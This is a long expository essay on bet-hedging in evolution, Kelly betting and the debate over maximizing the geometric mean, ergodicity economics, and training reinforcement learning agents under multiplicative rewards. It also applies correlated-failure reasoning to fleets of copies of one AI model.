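*Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes* (Haaland and Botero, 2019) models birds that nest in reeds beside a river. Higher nests lose more chicks to predators, and floods destroy the nests below the water level. A nest on the ground has a success of 1 in a year without a flood, and a nest just above the usual flood level has a success of 0.6 in any year.

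Suppose birds nest once in their lives and floods come one year in ten. Even if each flood destroys 99% of ground nests, ground nesters have a geometric mean of 0.63 under the model's formula, which is still higher than that of high nesters. High nesting does better only if floods destroy more than about 99.4% of ground nests. If floods come one year in four, the threshold falls to 87%. The reckless strategy can therefore still do better when a disaster spares only a few individuals, as long as the survivors multiply quickly and the population is large enough for some to survive. In Haaland and Botero's simulations, high nesting evolved when floods were frequent and widespread and birds raised few clutches in a lifetime.

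The number of clutches matters because outcomes within a lifetime add up before they multiply across generations. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen compare a safe choice worth 1.8 with a risky one worth 0.2 or 3.8, which averages 2. They first assume that the conditions at each decision are the same for everyone. Their formula then gives risk-takers a geometric mean per decision of 0.87 if individuals face one such decision before reproducing, 1.32 if they face two, 1.78 if they face five and 1.91 if they face ten. The safe choice is therefore a successful hedge with one, two or five decisions but lowers the geometric mean with ten, even though the risk at each decision is still fully shared.

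### Varied attitudes to risk

In diversified hedging, individuals can differ in their choices rather than their bodies. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, give an example in which each individual chooses between one offspring for certain and a gamble that yields 4 or 0.25 with equal probability. The gamble has the same result for everyone who takes it. If everyone takes the safe option, the population's geometric mean growth factor is 1. If everyone gambles, it is also 1, the square root of 4 × 0.25. But if half of them gamble, the population multiplies by 2.5 in good generations and 0.625 in bad ones, for a geometric mean of 1.25.

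Individuals who all have log utility cannot achieve this split, because they all rank the options alike. Heller and Nehama show that individuals who differ in risk aversion can achieve it. Under the optimal distribution, the least risk-averse individual values a gamble at its arithmetic mean and the most risk-averse at its harmonic mean.

They tested simpler distributions in a simulation with 10.7 million random choices between a safe option and a gamble:

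| Population | Shortfall from the best possible growth factor |
|---|---|
| All indifferent to risk | 7.7% |
| All with log utility | 2.1% |
| Risk aversion spread evenly from indifference to the harmonic mean | 0.14% |

This result is compatible with using the geometric mean as the population's criterion, because the best possible growth factor is itself a geometric mean. The mistake is to give each member that criterion and expect the population as a whole to satisfy it. Individuals who chose at random with the right probabilities would do equally well, though Heller and Nehama note that no ordinary utility function would make them prefer to randomize. Their analysis covers only one risky option at a time, so it doesn't show how a population should spread itself over several.

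### Do organisms really hedge?

The biologist Andrew Simons ranked the evidence for bet-hedging in six grades. The weakest is a description of a trait that might be a hedge. Better evidence includes measurements of how much the relevant conditions vary, a genetic basis for the variation among individuals, and a demonstration that the variation affects fitness. The two strongest grades require an experiment in which the trait raises geometric mean fitness under fluctuating conditions, and a match between the observed amount of hedging and the amount that theory predicts.

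Few traits are easy to take that far. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* concerns fruit flies, which differ individually in how strongly they move toward light. Light and temperature fluctuate more in Finland than in Kenya, and strains from the two countries differ in how variable their flies are, even in the laboratory. The study places its own evidence only in the third grade, because nobody has shown that a fly's preference affects its fitness. Other studies have found no pattern, including *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability*, which examined annual killifishes.

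Desert annuals remain the standard case in the field, but even there, how much they benefit from hedging is uncertain. Cohen's model assumes that all seeds germinating in the same year have the same fitness, which makes the correlation r equal to 1. Starrfelt and Kokko point out that newer studies also find variation within years, which lowers r and may reduce the need for a seed bank. Spreading germination over several years can also stop sister plants from competing, an advantage unrelated to risk.

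Microbes provide some of the clearest mechanisms for hedging. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* describes a fast-growing population of genetically identical *E. coli* in which about one cell in a million stops growing. These dormant cells, called persisters, can survive an antibiotic that kills growing cells. They are not resistant mutants, since a population grown from a single persister contains the same small share of persisters as before. Keeping one cell in a million dormant lowers average growth by only about a millionth, and a population of a billion cells would still have about a thousand survivors after the drug had killed the rest.

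Larger dormant shares can also raise long-run growth. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in temporally fluctuating environments* (Browning and Hamis, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which active cells grow at an average rate of 1 per hour, but large fluctuations reduce their long-run rate to 0.5. Dormant cells average only 0.3. When about 32% of the population is dormant, its average rate falls to about 0.78, but its long-run rate rises to 0.56. This gain assumes that dormant cells tend to do well when active ones do badly. If the two types' growth rates were perfectly correlated, the paper's formula would give a best long-run rate of about 0.52.

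Beaumont and colleagues showed in *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* that random switching between types can evolve from scratch. They grew 12 lines of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in broth, alternating between still and shaken flasks. Every three days they spread the cells on plates, discarded all colonies that looked like the round's founding type, and started the next round from one colony of the most common new type. At the ninth round, 2 of the 12 lines evolved genotypes that switched at random between opaque and translucent colonies.

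This is strong evidence that selection can produce switching, but weaker evidence that it often does so in nature. Whichever type had founded the round was given a fitness of zero, so a genotype that produced only one type could continue only through a mutation. The flasks also alternated on a regular schedule. According to *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant*, biologists broadly agree that demonstrating hedging requires unpredictable changes, where sensing and responding would lower fitness overall.

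### From lineages to copies of a model

Frank extends the argument from biology to investors, noting that a financial strategy's overall results vary more when its followers' returns are highly correlated. Applying the argument to AI takes some further inference.

The first inference is that copies of one model face risk that is closer to shared than independent. Copies have the same weights, so a condition that makes one copy fail will usually make the others that meet it fail too. If someone moves the coin in Langosco and colleagues' video game, every copy of the trained agent should run past it. The correlation depends mainly on how many copies meet the condition at once, as it does with the flooded nests. An oddly formatted file in one office affects few copies, but a change to a website that millions of agents use affects nearly all of them.

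Even a small correlation matters at this scale. Suppose a million copies each do one task a day and fail 1% of the time, for an average of 10,000 failures a day. If the failures are independent, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 100. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 10,000. This could happen if the failure rate were 0.9% on 99 days out of 100 and 10.9% on the remaining day. A developer who compared pairs of copies would hardly notice the correlation, but about 109,000 copies would fail on the bad day.

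However, shared risk justifies the geometric mean only if losses also compound. Losses compound when a bad day reduces what later days can build on, for example by driving away a share of the customers or destroying equipment the agents need. Separate small tasks with independent errors meet neither condition, so the arithmetic mean is the better criterion for them.

Where both conditions hold, a developer could deploy a cautious policy, a randomizing policy or a varied set of models. We can roughly compare these using Heller and Nehama's gamble, if we treat the offspring as resources that the developer reinvests and divides equally among all copies each period. A policy of never gambling has a geometric mean of 1. A policy under which each copy gambles with probability one half reaches 1.25, as does a fleet in which half the models always gamble and half never do. The randomizing policy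 reaches 1.25 only if each copy's choice is drawn separately. If all copies share one random draw, the geometric mean is 1.

Randomizing helps only when the copies know their options and the options fail under different circumstances. If all copies misread the situation in the same way, they will randomize among actions that rest on the same mistake. Models with different training may misread different situations, so a varied set could protect against errors that randomizing cannot. By the correlation formula, if the failures of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, ten models together have 55% of the variance of one, and no number of models can bring it below 50%. Models trained on similar data by similar methods may well have such correlated failures. The relevant correlation is the one in the rare conditions that cause serious damage.

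Variety can also increase risk. Suppose each of ten models has a 1% chance of a disastrous failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is negligible, but the chance that at least one fails is 9.6%. For ten copies of a single model that always fail together, both chances are 1%. A varied set is therefore safer when one working model can replace the rest, as a few surviving seeds can restart a population, but more dangerous when a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. In that case caution is the better hedge, because it lowers each model's chance of failure.

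Diversified hedging also sacrifices individuals. A plant lineage can survive when some of its seeds sprout in a drought and die, but a company could not defend a fleet in which one car in ten drove fast on a possibly icy road in case it was dry. Passengers would bear the losses, and the time that other cars saved would not compensate them.

Caution has limits, as Haaland and Botero's simulated birds illustrate. In some simulations with rare floods, ground nesters displaced the cautious high nesters during the long quiet intervals, and the next floods left too few birds to sustain the population. By analogy, competition between AI developers could eliminate cautious policies before the event that would have justified them. Populations that did evolve high nests coped well with the floods they had evolved with, but they were vulnerable when floods began to rise higher.

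## Kelly betting and the dispute over maximizing the logarithm

The coin toss ruins almost everyone who keeps staking everything on it. But each unit staked gains 5% on average, so a player who staked only part of her wealth each time could hope to profit in the long run. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how much to stake in such games.

### The best stake

If the player stakes a fraction f of her current wealth in every round, heads multiplies her wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails multiplies it by 1 − 0.4f. Her growth rate is

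g(f) = 0.5 ln(1 + 0.5f) + 0.5 ln(1 − 0.4f)

The derivative is 0.25/(1 + 0.5f) − 0.2/(1 − 0.4f). Setting it to zero and cross-multiplying gives 0.25 − 0.1f = 0.2 + 0.1f, so f = 1/4. At that stake her wealth grows by about 0.6% a round. Direct calculation gives the following results for a player who starts with 100:

| Fraction staked, f | Growth per round | Median wealth after 100 rounds | Expected wealth after 100 rounds |
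|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.5% | 159 | 186 |
| 1/4 | 0.6% | 186 | 346 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 100 | 1,181 |
| 3/4 | −1.9% | 15 | 3,970 |
| 1 | −5.1% | 0.5 | 13,150 |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, just as the average yield rose with the germination fraction in the seed bank. But staking too much slows growth more than staking too little by the same factor. Half the best stake keeps three-quarters of the growth rate, while double the best stake leaves none, because one head and one tail then multiply wealth by 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Many gamblers and investors therefore stake a fixed fraction of the amount the formula gives, which is called fractional Kelly.

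### Horse races and private wires

Kelly's general case resembles a horse race. Horse i wins with probability p_i, and a winning bet on it returns o_i for each unit staked, including the stake. The bettor divides all her wealth among the horses and puts the fraction f_i on horse i. When that horse wins, her wealth is multiplied by f_i × o_i, so her growth rate is

Σ p_i log(f_i o_i) = Σ p_i log o_i + Σ p_i log f_i

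Only the last sum depends on her bets, and it is greatest when every f_i equals p_i, which is called proportional betting. A horse with a 60% chance of winning gets 60% of the money whether it pays 2 or 3, although the payout affects how fast her wealth grows. Misjudging the probabilities lowers the growth rate.

The result holds when the racetrack keeps nothing. If it takes a cut, the bettor does better to hold some money back, and the odds start to matter. Kelly noticed that she should then sometimes make a bet that loses money on average. Suppose three horses have winning chances of 60%, 30% and 10% and return 2, 3 and 5 times the stake. Only the first is a favorable bet, since a unit staked on the second brings back 0.9 on average and a unit on the third 0.5. If she bets on the first horse alone, her best stake is 20% of her wealth, which grows by 2.0% a race. Kelly's procedure puts 30%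 on the first horse and 10% on the second, which raises growth to 2.7%. The bet on the second horse reduces her loss when that horse wins, so she can stake more on the first.

Kelly's main interest was in the value of information. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that reports the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams while bookmakers still accept bets at even money. If the wire were always right, she would bet everything and double her money each time. Suppose instead that each report is right with probability p. Her best stake is then 2p − 1, and her growth rate, with logarithms to base 2, is

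1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This quantity is the mutual information between the report and the result, the number of bits by which a report reduces uncertainty about who won. A wire that is right three times out of four carries 0.19 bits per game, so a gambler who stakes half her wealth on each game doubles her wealth about every five games. If she staked everything each time, she would have a 6% chance of surviving ten games. Kelly showed that when the track takes no cut, a signal raises the best growth rate by exactly its mutual information, whatever the odds.

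A lineage that produces several types of offspring is in effect betting on which kind of year will come. If each type can reproduce only in its own kind of year, the algebra is the same as for the horse race, and the best share of each type equals the frequency of its kind of year. The germination fraction approached this limit as yields grew. By the same algebra, a cue that all members of the lineage receive would raise the lineage's growth rate by the mutual information between the cue and the kind of year. Tal and Tran caution that the matching rule no longer applies directly when the wrong type can still reproduce. For this reason, the best share of specialist A in the Philippi and Seger example was 44% rather than half.

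### What Breiman proved

Kelly compared his gambler only with rivals who always divide their money in the same way, leaving open how the gambler would fare against a rival who changed tactics in response to past wins and losses. Breiman answered that question in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*. He assumed a game with finitely many outcomes of known probability, independent rounds, the same available bets each round, and infinitely divisible money. The Kelly bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth in every round, while the rival may use any rule that depends on past outcomes.

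By one theorem, the rival's wealth divided by the Kelly bettor's almost surely converges to a finite limit, and the expected value of that limit is at most 1. A rival who deviates from Kelly betting only on the first toss may still get lucky and stay ahead forever.

A second theorem applies when the rival never risks total ruin. In each round, the rival's expected logarithmic growth falls short of the maximum by some amount, possibly zero. If these shortfalls add up to infinity, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's almost surely tends to infinity; otherwise it does not. Later authors call a strategy whose shortfalls add up to infinity "essentially different". Staking an eighth on every coin toss is one example, because the same small shortfall recurs in each round.

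The remaining theorem concerns the time needed to reach a target wealth. It requires a favorable game and a technical condition that the coin toss satisfies. As the target grows, the expected number of extra rounds that a rival needs to reach it approaches the sum of the rival's shortfalls divided by the best growth rate. For smaller targets a rival may be quicker, but only by a bounded number of rounds. In the coin toss, multiplying wealth a thousandfold takes roughly 1,100 rounds at a stake of one quarter and 1,500 at one eighth. Algoet and Cover later extended the growth result to outcomes that are not independent.

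None of these theorems makes the Kelly bettor safe over a fixed number of rounds. After 100 tosses at the best stake, about 31% of players have less than they started with. Breiman also considered a gambler who must reach a target by a deadline. A gambler with half of the required sum and one even-money bet left should stake everything, regardless of how that affects the growth rate.

The outcome of Kelly betting can remain uncertain even after hundreds of bets. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports a simulation of 1,000 gamblers who each made 700 bets with an average gain of 14% on the amount staked. With the Kelly stake, 166 gamblers multiplied their money more than a hundredfold, but 130 failed to finish ahead and the worst loss was 98%. With half the stake, only one gambler did that well, 46 failed to finish ahead,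 and the worst loss was 85.5%.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion that he should maximize the mean logarithm of wealth. *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, first published in 1979, opens by granting that someone who maximizes it will beat him with a probability that approaches one. That conclusion also requires the premise that people ought to prefer whatever strategy almost surely finishes ahead. But the probability of finishing ahead doesn't measure the size of the lead, and the rare cases in which the other strategy wins may matter more to someone than all the rest.

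*The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling* (Samuelson, 2011), a reprint of a 1971 article, proves the point with a family of utility functions, which assign a value to each amount of wealth and include the square root. A coin-tosser who values wealth by its square root would choose f to maximize 0.5√(1 + 0.5f) + 0.5√(1 − 0.4f), which gives f = 1/2, the stake at which her growth rate is zero. Because the rounds are independent and she always stakes a fraction of her wealth, the answer is the same whether 1 round remains or 1,000.

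After 1,000 rounds, a Kelly bettor would be richer than her with a probability of about 96%, but she would still not want to trade places. The sure sum she would accept in place of staking a half is about 22 times as large as the sum she would accept in place of staking a quarter, and the gap widens as the game gets longer. A long horizon therefore does not make the Kelly stake approximately right for her. The Kelly stake is also wrong for more cautious people, such as someone who values wealth w at −1/w and would stake about an eighth.

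If utility has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth, the Kelly stake can be the best fixed fraction in the long run. Samuelson notes that even then, many nearby fractions eventually do equally well, and the true optimum changes with wealth. It is usually riskier than the Kelly stake when the player is poor and less risky when she is rich.

Ziemba, who favors Kelly betting, concedes that these objections are correct in theory but thinks they do not reduce the method's practical value. He cites a more modest claim by the economist Harry Markowitz, that if one portfolio almost surely overtakes another and then stays ahead forever, it is reasonable to say that it does better in the long run, although this does not show that an investor with a finite life should buy it. Kelly had made a similar concession in 1956, when he wrote that if the game ended after a set number of bets, the right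 stake would depend on how the gambler valued a fortune compared with being broke.

### What the axioms require

Samuelson worked within expected utility theory, which rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem assumes four conditions on a person's preferences among lotteries. Completeness means that she can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Continuity means that if she ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Independence means that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that yields A with some probability and C otherwise to the same gamble with B in place of A. Anyone who satisfies all four conditions behaves as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

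The axioms don't specify the utility function, so a logarithm of wealth is as admissible as a square root, but they do constrain how the resulting utilities can be used. Suppose that a utility function built this way assigns 3 to one outcome, 1 to a second and 7 to a third. An even gamble between the second and third has an expected utility of 4, so the person prefers it to the first outcome. The geometric mean of 1 and 7 is about 2.65, so an adviser who maximized the geometric mean of her utilities would recommend the first outcome, against the preference that the utilities were constructed to represent. Her utilities already reflect her attitude to risk, and taking their logarithm adds more caution.

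The adviser's recommendation also depends on where the zero of the utility scale is set, which is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every utility leaves expected-utility preferences unchanged, since it raises all the averages equally. But the geometric mean of 101 and 107 is about 103.96, which is more than 103, so the adviser would now recommend the gamble. The same applies to a reinforcement learning agent's reward. If the designer has already set the rewards so that twice the reward is worth twice as much, even under uncertainty, maximizing the logarithm of the return is not what the designer wants. A logarithm may be appropriate if the reward merely counts some resource that the agent reinvests.

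### Growth as an alternative to taste

The physicist Ole Peters and his colleagues deny that the logarithm expresses a preference. Their program, ergodicity economics, starts from the difference between expected wealth and one person's wealth over time. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, argues that mainstream economists ignored this difference and then brought in utility functions to explain why people turn down gambles with a positive expected value. On his account, people decline these gambles because accepting them repeatedly would make them poorer.

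In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli used logarithmic utility to explain why nobody would pay much for the St. Petersburg game, whose expected payout is infinite. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* points out that his formula is mathematically equivalent to maximizing growth over time, but that this cannot have been his reason for using it, because he also accepted a square-root utility, which does not maximize growth. It adds that people can use the freedom to choose any utility function to justify recklessness. The square-root player above is an example, because she stakes so much that her typical wealth never grows.

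Ergodicity economics replaces the choice of a utility function with a calculation. One specifies how wealth changes from one decision to the next, finds a transformation of wealth whose rate of change is ergodic, and maximizes the average of that rate. The transformation is the logarithm if gains multiply and wealth itself if they add. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) extends the method to other kinds of dynamics and identifies the transformation with the utility function of expected utility theory. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, provides the axioms that a person's preferences must satisfy for her to maximize growth in this sense, so that economists can see where the two theories differ.

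Expected utility theory and growth maximization differ most visibly when the dynamics change. In the usual form of expected utility theory, a person has a stable utility function, whereas a growth maximizer should switch functions when gains multiply instead of adding. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports that experimental subjects shifted from approximately linear utility in additive gambles to approximately logarithmic utility in multiplicative ones. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, also exposed participants to different wealth dynamics and found that the transformations predicted their choices. Experiments of this kind provide evidence about how people behave, but they cannot answer Samuelson's question of whether someone with other preferences would be making a mistake.

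Economists have objected that expected utility theory never assumed ergodicity, because it compares probability distributions and need not average over time. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as the old growth-optimal approach with a new metaphysical justification, and they argue that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Econ Journal Watch published their article in September 2023 together with a response, *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023). In it, Peters and ten co-authors say that Ford and Kay wrongly took the theory to apply only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They say that in the settings where they use it, uncertainty is large and experiments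 can distinguish its predictions from those of expected utility theory.

The reply answers the charge of triviality but makes Samuelson's objection harder to answer. In the infinite limit, the faster-growing strategy is certain to be ahead, so anyone who prefers more money to less will choose it, whatever their attitude to risk. After any finite number of rounds, the strategies have different spreads of outcomes, and choosing the one with the highest growth rate means accepting a particular attitude toward those spreads. The mathematics of growth can explain why that attitude is common among surviving investors and lineages, but it cannot show that the square-root player has made an error.

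### Geometric rationality

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, defends the geometric mean on different grounds. In the essay series *Geometric Rationality*, he uses the term for methods that tend to maximize the geometric mean of some natural feature of the world or of oneself. Examples include Kelly betting; Nash bargaining, in which the parties choose the option that maximizes the product of their gains relative to having no agreement; and Thompson sampling, in which a learner picks each action with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one.

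Garrabrant defends Kelly betting on grounds of fairness. A person who is unsure which horse will win can treat her hypotheses as parties who each control a share of her money equal to their probability. If each party bets its share on its own horse, the result is proportional betting. This reasoning applies even to a single race, so it avoids the objection that no one lives forever. But it assumes that hypotheses deserve something like fair treatment.

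His formal version combines two kinds of average. The agent has several utility functions, perhaps because it is a group, and each has a weight. It calculates the expected value of each function in the ordinary way and then takes the weighted geometric mean across the functions. The second step is what breaks the independence axiom. Garrabrant's example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who must choose a city. The following values are an illustration in the spirit of his story:

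| City | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

Between Atlanta and Boston, the couple choose Boston. But if there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, where they would then move, and they must decide in advance where to go otherwise, they choose Atlanta as the fallback. With Atlanta, Alice's expected value is 2.4 and Bob's is 8.2, for a product of 19.7. With Boston, the product is 2 × 8.6 = 17.2. This reversal violates the independence axiom. It happens because Bob already does so well if they move to California that Alice should have her way if they don't.

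The same couple would sometimes rather randomize than pick one city. If they go to Atlanta with probability 1/4 and to Boston otherwise, Alice and Bob each expect 2.5, and the product is 6.25, which is higher than for either city alone. An expected utility maximizer never strictly prefers a lottery to the best of its prizes. In Garrabrant's view, an agent with several legitimate interests can give each fair weight by randomizing.

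The standard objection is that such an agent can be exploited. Once the job falls through, someone could offer to swap Atlanta for Boston for a penny, and according to the table the couple should pay, although they could have had Boston for free. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse and keep to their original plan, because Bob's interests had received ample weight in the outcome that did not happen. This reply works if they can bind themselves to the plan. But Bob must then accept a worse city as compensation for good fortune he never had, and many decision theorists would regard that as the mistake the axiom is meant to prevent.

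A more basic difficulty is that the choice depends on where the zero points are set. If Bob's values were 11 for Atlanta and 13 for Boston, the gap between them would be the same, but the products would be 44 and 26, and the couple would choose Atlanta. Nash bargaining sets zero at the outcome of no agreement, which makes sense for two people who can walk away but less sense for a single agent with mixed motives. Garrabrant acknowledges he does not know where the zero points should come from in general and that his essays are not yet a complete theory.

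He also describes a case in which using the geometric mean makes little difference. A donor who wants a large charitable fund to grow, and whose own gift is a tiny part of it, should come close to maximizing the gift's expected size, because a logarithm is almost a straight line over small changes. This does not hold when many donors make correlated decisions, because together they can substantially change the size of the whole fund.

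### When utility itself is averaged

In *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, Harwood proposes applying the geometric mean directly to whatever has moral value, such as the number of lives saved. Harwood rejects the common description of this as ordinary expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. Two people could agree on how good every certain outcome is and still disagree about how to average over uncertain ones. On this view, calling their dispute a difference in utility functions assumes that all choices must maximize an arithmetic average.

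Whether this works depends on what the utilities measure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern infer utilities from choices among lotteries, so two people who choose different lotteries have different utilities by definition. Harwood needs a scale of goodness that is defined without reference to risk. A count of lives may provide one, and it has a natural zero, but the combined goodness of health, freedom and knowledge has no obvious unit or zero.

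Maximizing the expected number of people would recommend a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling the population and a 49% chance of ending it. Few people would agree to that. Maximizing the geometric mean would rule it out, but Harwood concedes that this makes every nonzero chance of extinction equally bad, as it did with lineages. A contributor to the online debate *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* thinks this could be useful, because a robot's designer could assign a utility of zero to states that the robot must always avoid. No finite utilities could achieve this with an arithmetic mean. But a robot can seldom rule out a bad state entirely. If every available action carried some risk of it, all would score zero and the robot would have no reason to prefer the safest.

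Harwood also presents a strong argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for the arithmetic mean. A thousand people are in danger. One option will certainly save one of them, chosen at random, and the other has a 1% chance of saving them all. Each person's chance of survival is 0.1% under the first option and 1% under the second, so all thousand would vote for the second. The geometric mean of lives saved is 1 for the first option and 0 for the second, so it favors the option they would all vote against. If we count everyone alive in the world instead of everyone saved, the stakes become small relative to the total and the geometric mean favors the second option. The ranking therefore depends on where we set the zero point, even though the facts are the same.

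### Logarithms across conditions

The argument for taking the logarithm of a resource is much stronger than the argument for taking the logarithm of utility. The argument for resources depends on growth that compounds. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, and in the long run he will almost surely finish ahead of anyone who divides it differently.

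A third use of the logarithm is to average a policy's scores across kinds of condition. For example, the owners of Baumann and colleagues' delivery robot may send it to a small town or a big city, and a developer could average the logarithms of its expected returns in the two places. This is Kelly's calculation if the robot alternates between them and its owners reinvest its earnings, so that each stay multiplies what they have. If the robot goes to one place and stays there, the average is not a growth rate, and Breiman's theorems do not apply to it.

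Even without compounding, a developer could defend averaging logarithms as a compromise between conditions, much as Garrabrant's couple compromise between spouses. The developer would then have to justify the zero point of the reward. In the first section, a policy that scores 10 in nine conditions and 1 in the tenth had a slightly lower geometric mean than one that always scores 8. Adding a fixed bonus of 10 to every run raises the geometric means to 18.8 and 18, so the uneven policy wins. The bonus would not change how the average-case objective, maximin or minimax regret ranks the two policies.

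## Training agents to maximize long-run growth

Kelly's gambler knows the odds and can calculate how much to bet, but a reinforcement learning agent has to learn a policy from the rewards it collects. Standard algorithms train it to maximize expected return. The resulting policy can be ruinous over one long run if the rewards are non-ergodic, meaning the average reward across many runs differs from the average over time in a single run.

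### When rewards are non-ergodic

Baumann and colleagues give conditions under which the two averages agree in the long run. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and each reward depends only on the latest action and the resulting change of state. Wherever the agent starts, its policy leads it into the same group of states, which it keeps revisiting without following a fixed cycle. The effect of early luck then fades, and the average reward in every run approaches the same value.

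Multiplicative rewards violate these conditions because the size of each gain depends on earlier gains, as in the coin toss. A designer can make rewards depend only on the current state again by including the player's wealth in that state, but wealth never settles into a stable distribution, so the averages still differ.

Drifting environments cause a similar problem, since a policy's rewards last month may be a poor predictor of its rewards next month. A fixed world can also appear to drift when it is too complicated for the agent to model, or when other agents in it are still learning.

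Ergodicity also fails when the world consists of separate parts, because a single run samples only one of them. For example, owners might send the delivery robot to either the small town or the big city.

Finally, some states are permanent, such as the delivery robot's destruction. With a 1% risk on each trip, a robot that always takes the fast route has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. On average it completes 99 deliveries, worth 8,910 points. A robot that always takes the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning, so its long-run average is 80 points a trip, while the fast-route robot's is almost surely zero.

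However, the long-run average cannot distinguish between routes that all carry some risk of destruction. If the slow route carried a 0.1% risk, its long-run average would be zero, the same as the fast route's. Yet the slower robot would earn an average of about 79,900 points before its destruction, nine times as many as the faster one. The expected lifetime total, an ordinary expected value, ranks the routes correctly.

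Rewards can be ergodic even when their total is unsteady. If an agent gains or loses one point per step with equal probability, its total tends to move further from zero over time, but its average reward per step almost surely approaches zero, which is also the expected value. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) presents such rewards as non-ergodic, although they are ergodic by the paper's own definition.

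### Why average-reward learning is not enough

Baumann and colleagues conclude that average-reward reinforcement learning would not solve the ergodicity problem. The method maximizes reward per step over an unlimited horizon, but it takes the expected total over T steps, divides by T, and only then lets T grow. Because it takes the expectation first, it counts rare fortunes that a single run almost never meets. In the coin toss, staking everything maximizes expected wealth however long the game lasts, so it is also the best policy under the average-reward objective.

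That is right for the coin toss, but the average-reward objective fails seriously only when rewards can grow without limit. When rewards have fixed upper and lower limits, rare, very large rewards cannot dominate, and the objective equals the expected value of the single-run averages wherever those averages exist. For the delivery robot, the objective is zero for the fast route and 80 for the safe one, so maximizing it correctly selects the safe route.

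*Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) gives an extreme example of such growth. A process triples its reward each time it visits a particular state, and after each visit it has an even chance of leaving for good. The expected final reward is infinite, but half of all runs end with a reward of 3, and the geometric mean is 9. The paper also shows that maximizing the expected product of rewards can require a different policy from maximizing the expected sum of their logarithms, even though in any single run the sum is the logarithm of the product.

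*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) also extends average-reward learning, by introducing risk measures for agents that never stop learning. Its case study covers conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in a chosen worst fraction of cases. Such measures can make an agent more careful, but they do not make it maximize growth.

### Transforming the reward

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues tested whether a standard algorithm would learn a ruinous betting policy on the coin toss. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, with its default settings. The agent started with a wealth of 100 and chose what fraction to stake in each round. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds. They repeated the experiment with two other rewards, the change in the logarithm of wealth and the change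 in a transformation of wealth that they estimated from data.

| Reward in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth | Growth per round implied by the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 | −1.3% |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 | 0.4% |
| Change in transformed wealth | 17,517 | 956,884 | 0.5% |

The ordinary PPO agent lost almost everything in a typical run, but it took less risk than a perfect maximizer of expected wealth, which would stake everything and typically end with about 10⁻²¹. The agent's median wealth corresponds to a constant stake of about 0.69. Its policy also roughly served its objective of maximizing expected wealth. When Baumann and colleagues ran the same policy a million times, mean wealth was about 48,000, higher than the mean for the agent trained on logarithms. The earlier sample of a hundred runs was too small to include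 the rare runs that ended with very large wealth.

Neither of the other agents found the best policy, a constant stake of one quarter, which would give a median of about 49,800. The logarithm-trained agent's median and mean are both consistent with a stake of about one tenth. Results varied between training runs, and agents with transformed rewards sometimes settled on staking nothing. The learned transformation's higher median is therefore no reason to prefer it to the logarithm, which is known to be correct for this game.

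Ergodicity economics derives its transformation from known dynamics, but designers seldom know how an environment's rewards behave, so the method has to estimate one. Ideally, the changes in the transformed return h would have the same average and the same spread however large the return has become. The method approximates this by equalizing the spread alone. If v(u) is the variance of the next change when the current return is u, the transformation is

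h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u)

integrated up to x. In the coin toss, the next change is +0.5fu or −0.4fu, which has a standard deviation of 0.45fu. The integral of 1/u is the logarithm, so the formula recovers Kelly's criterion without anyone supplying it. If gains were additive, v would be constant and h would be a straight line, which leaves the expected return as the objective.

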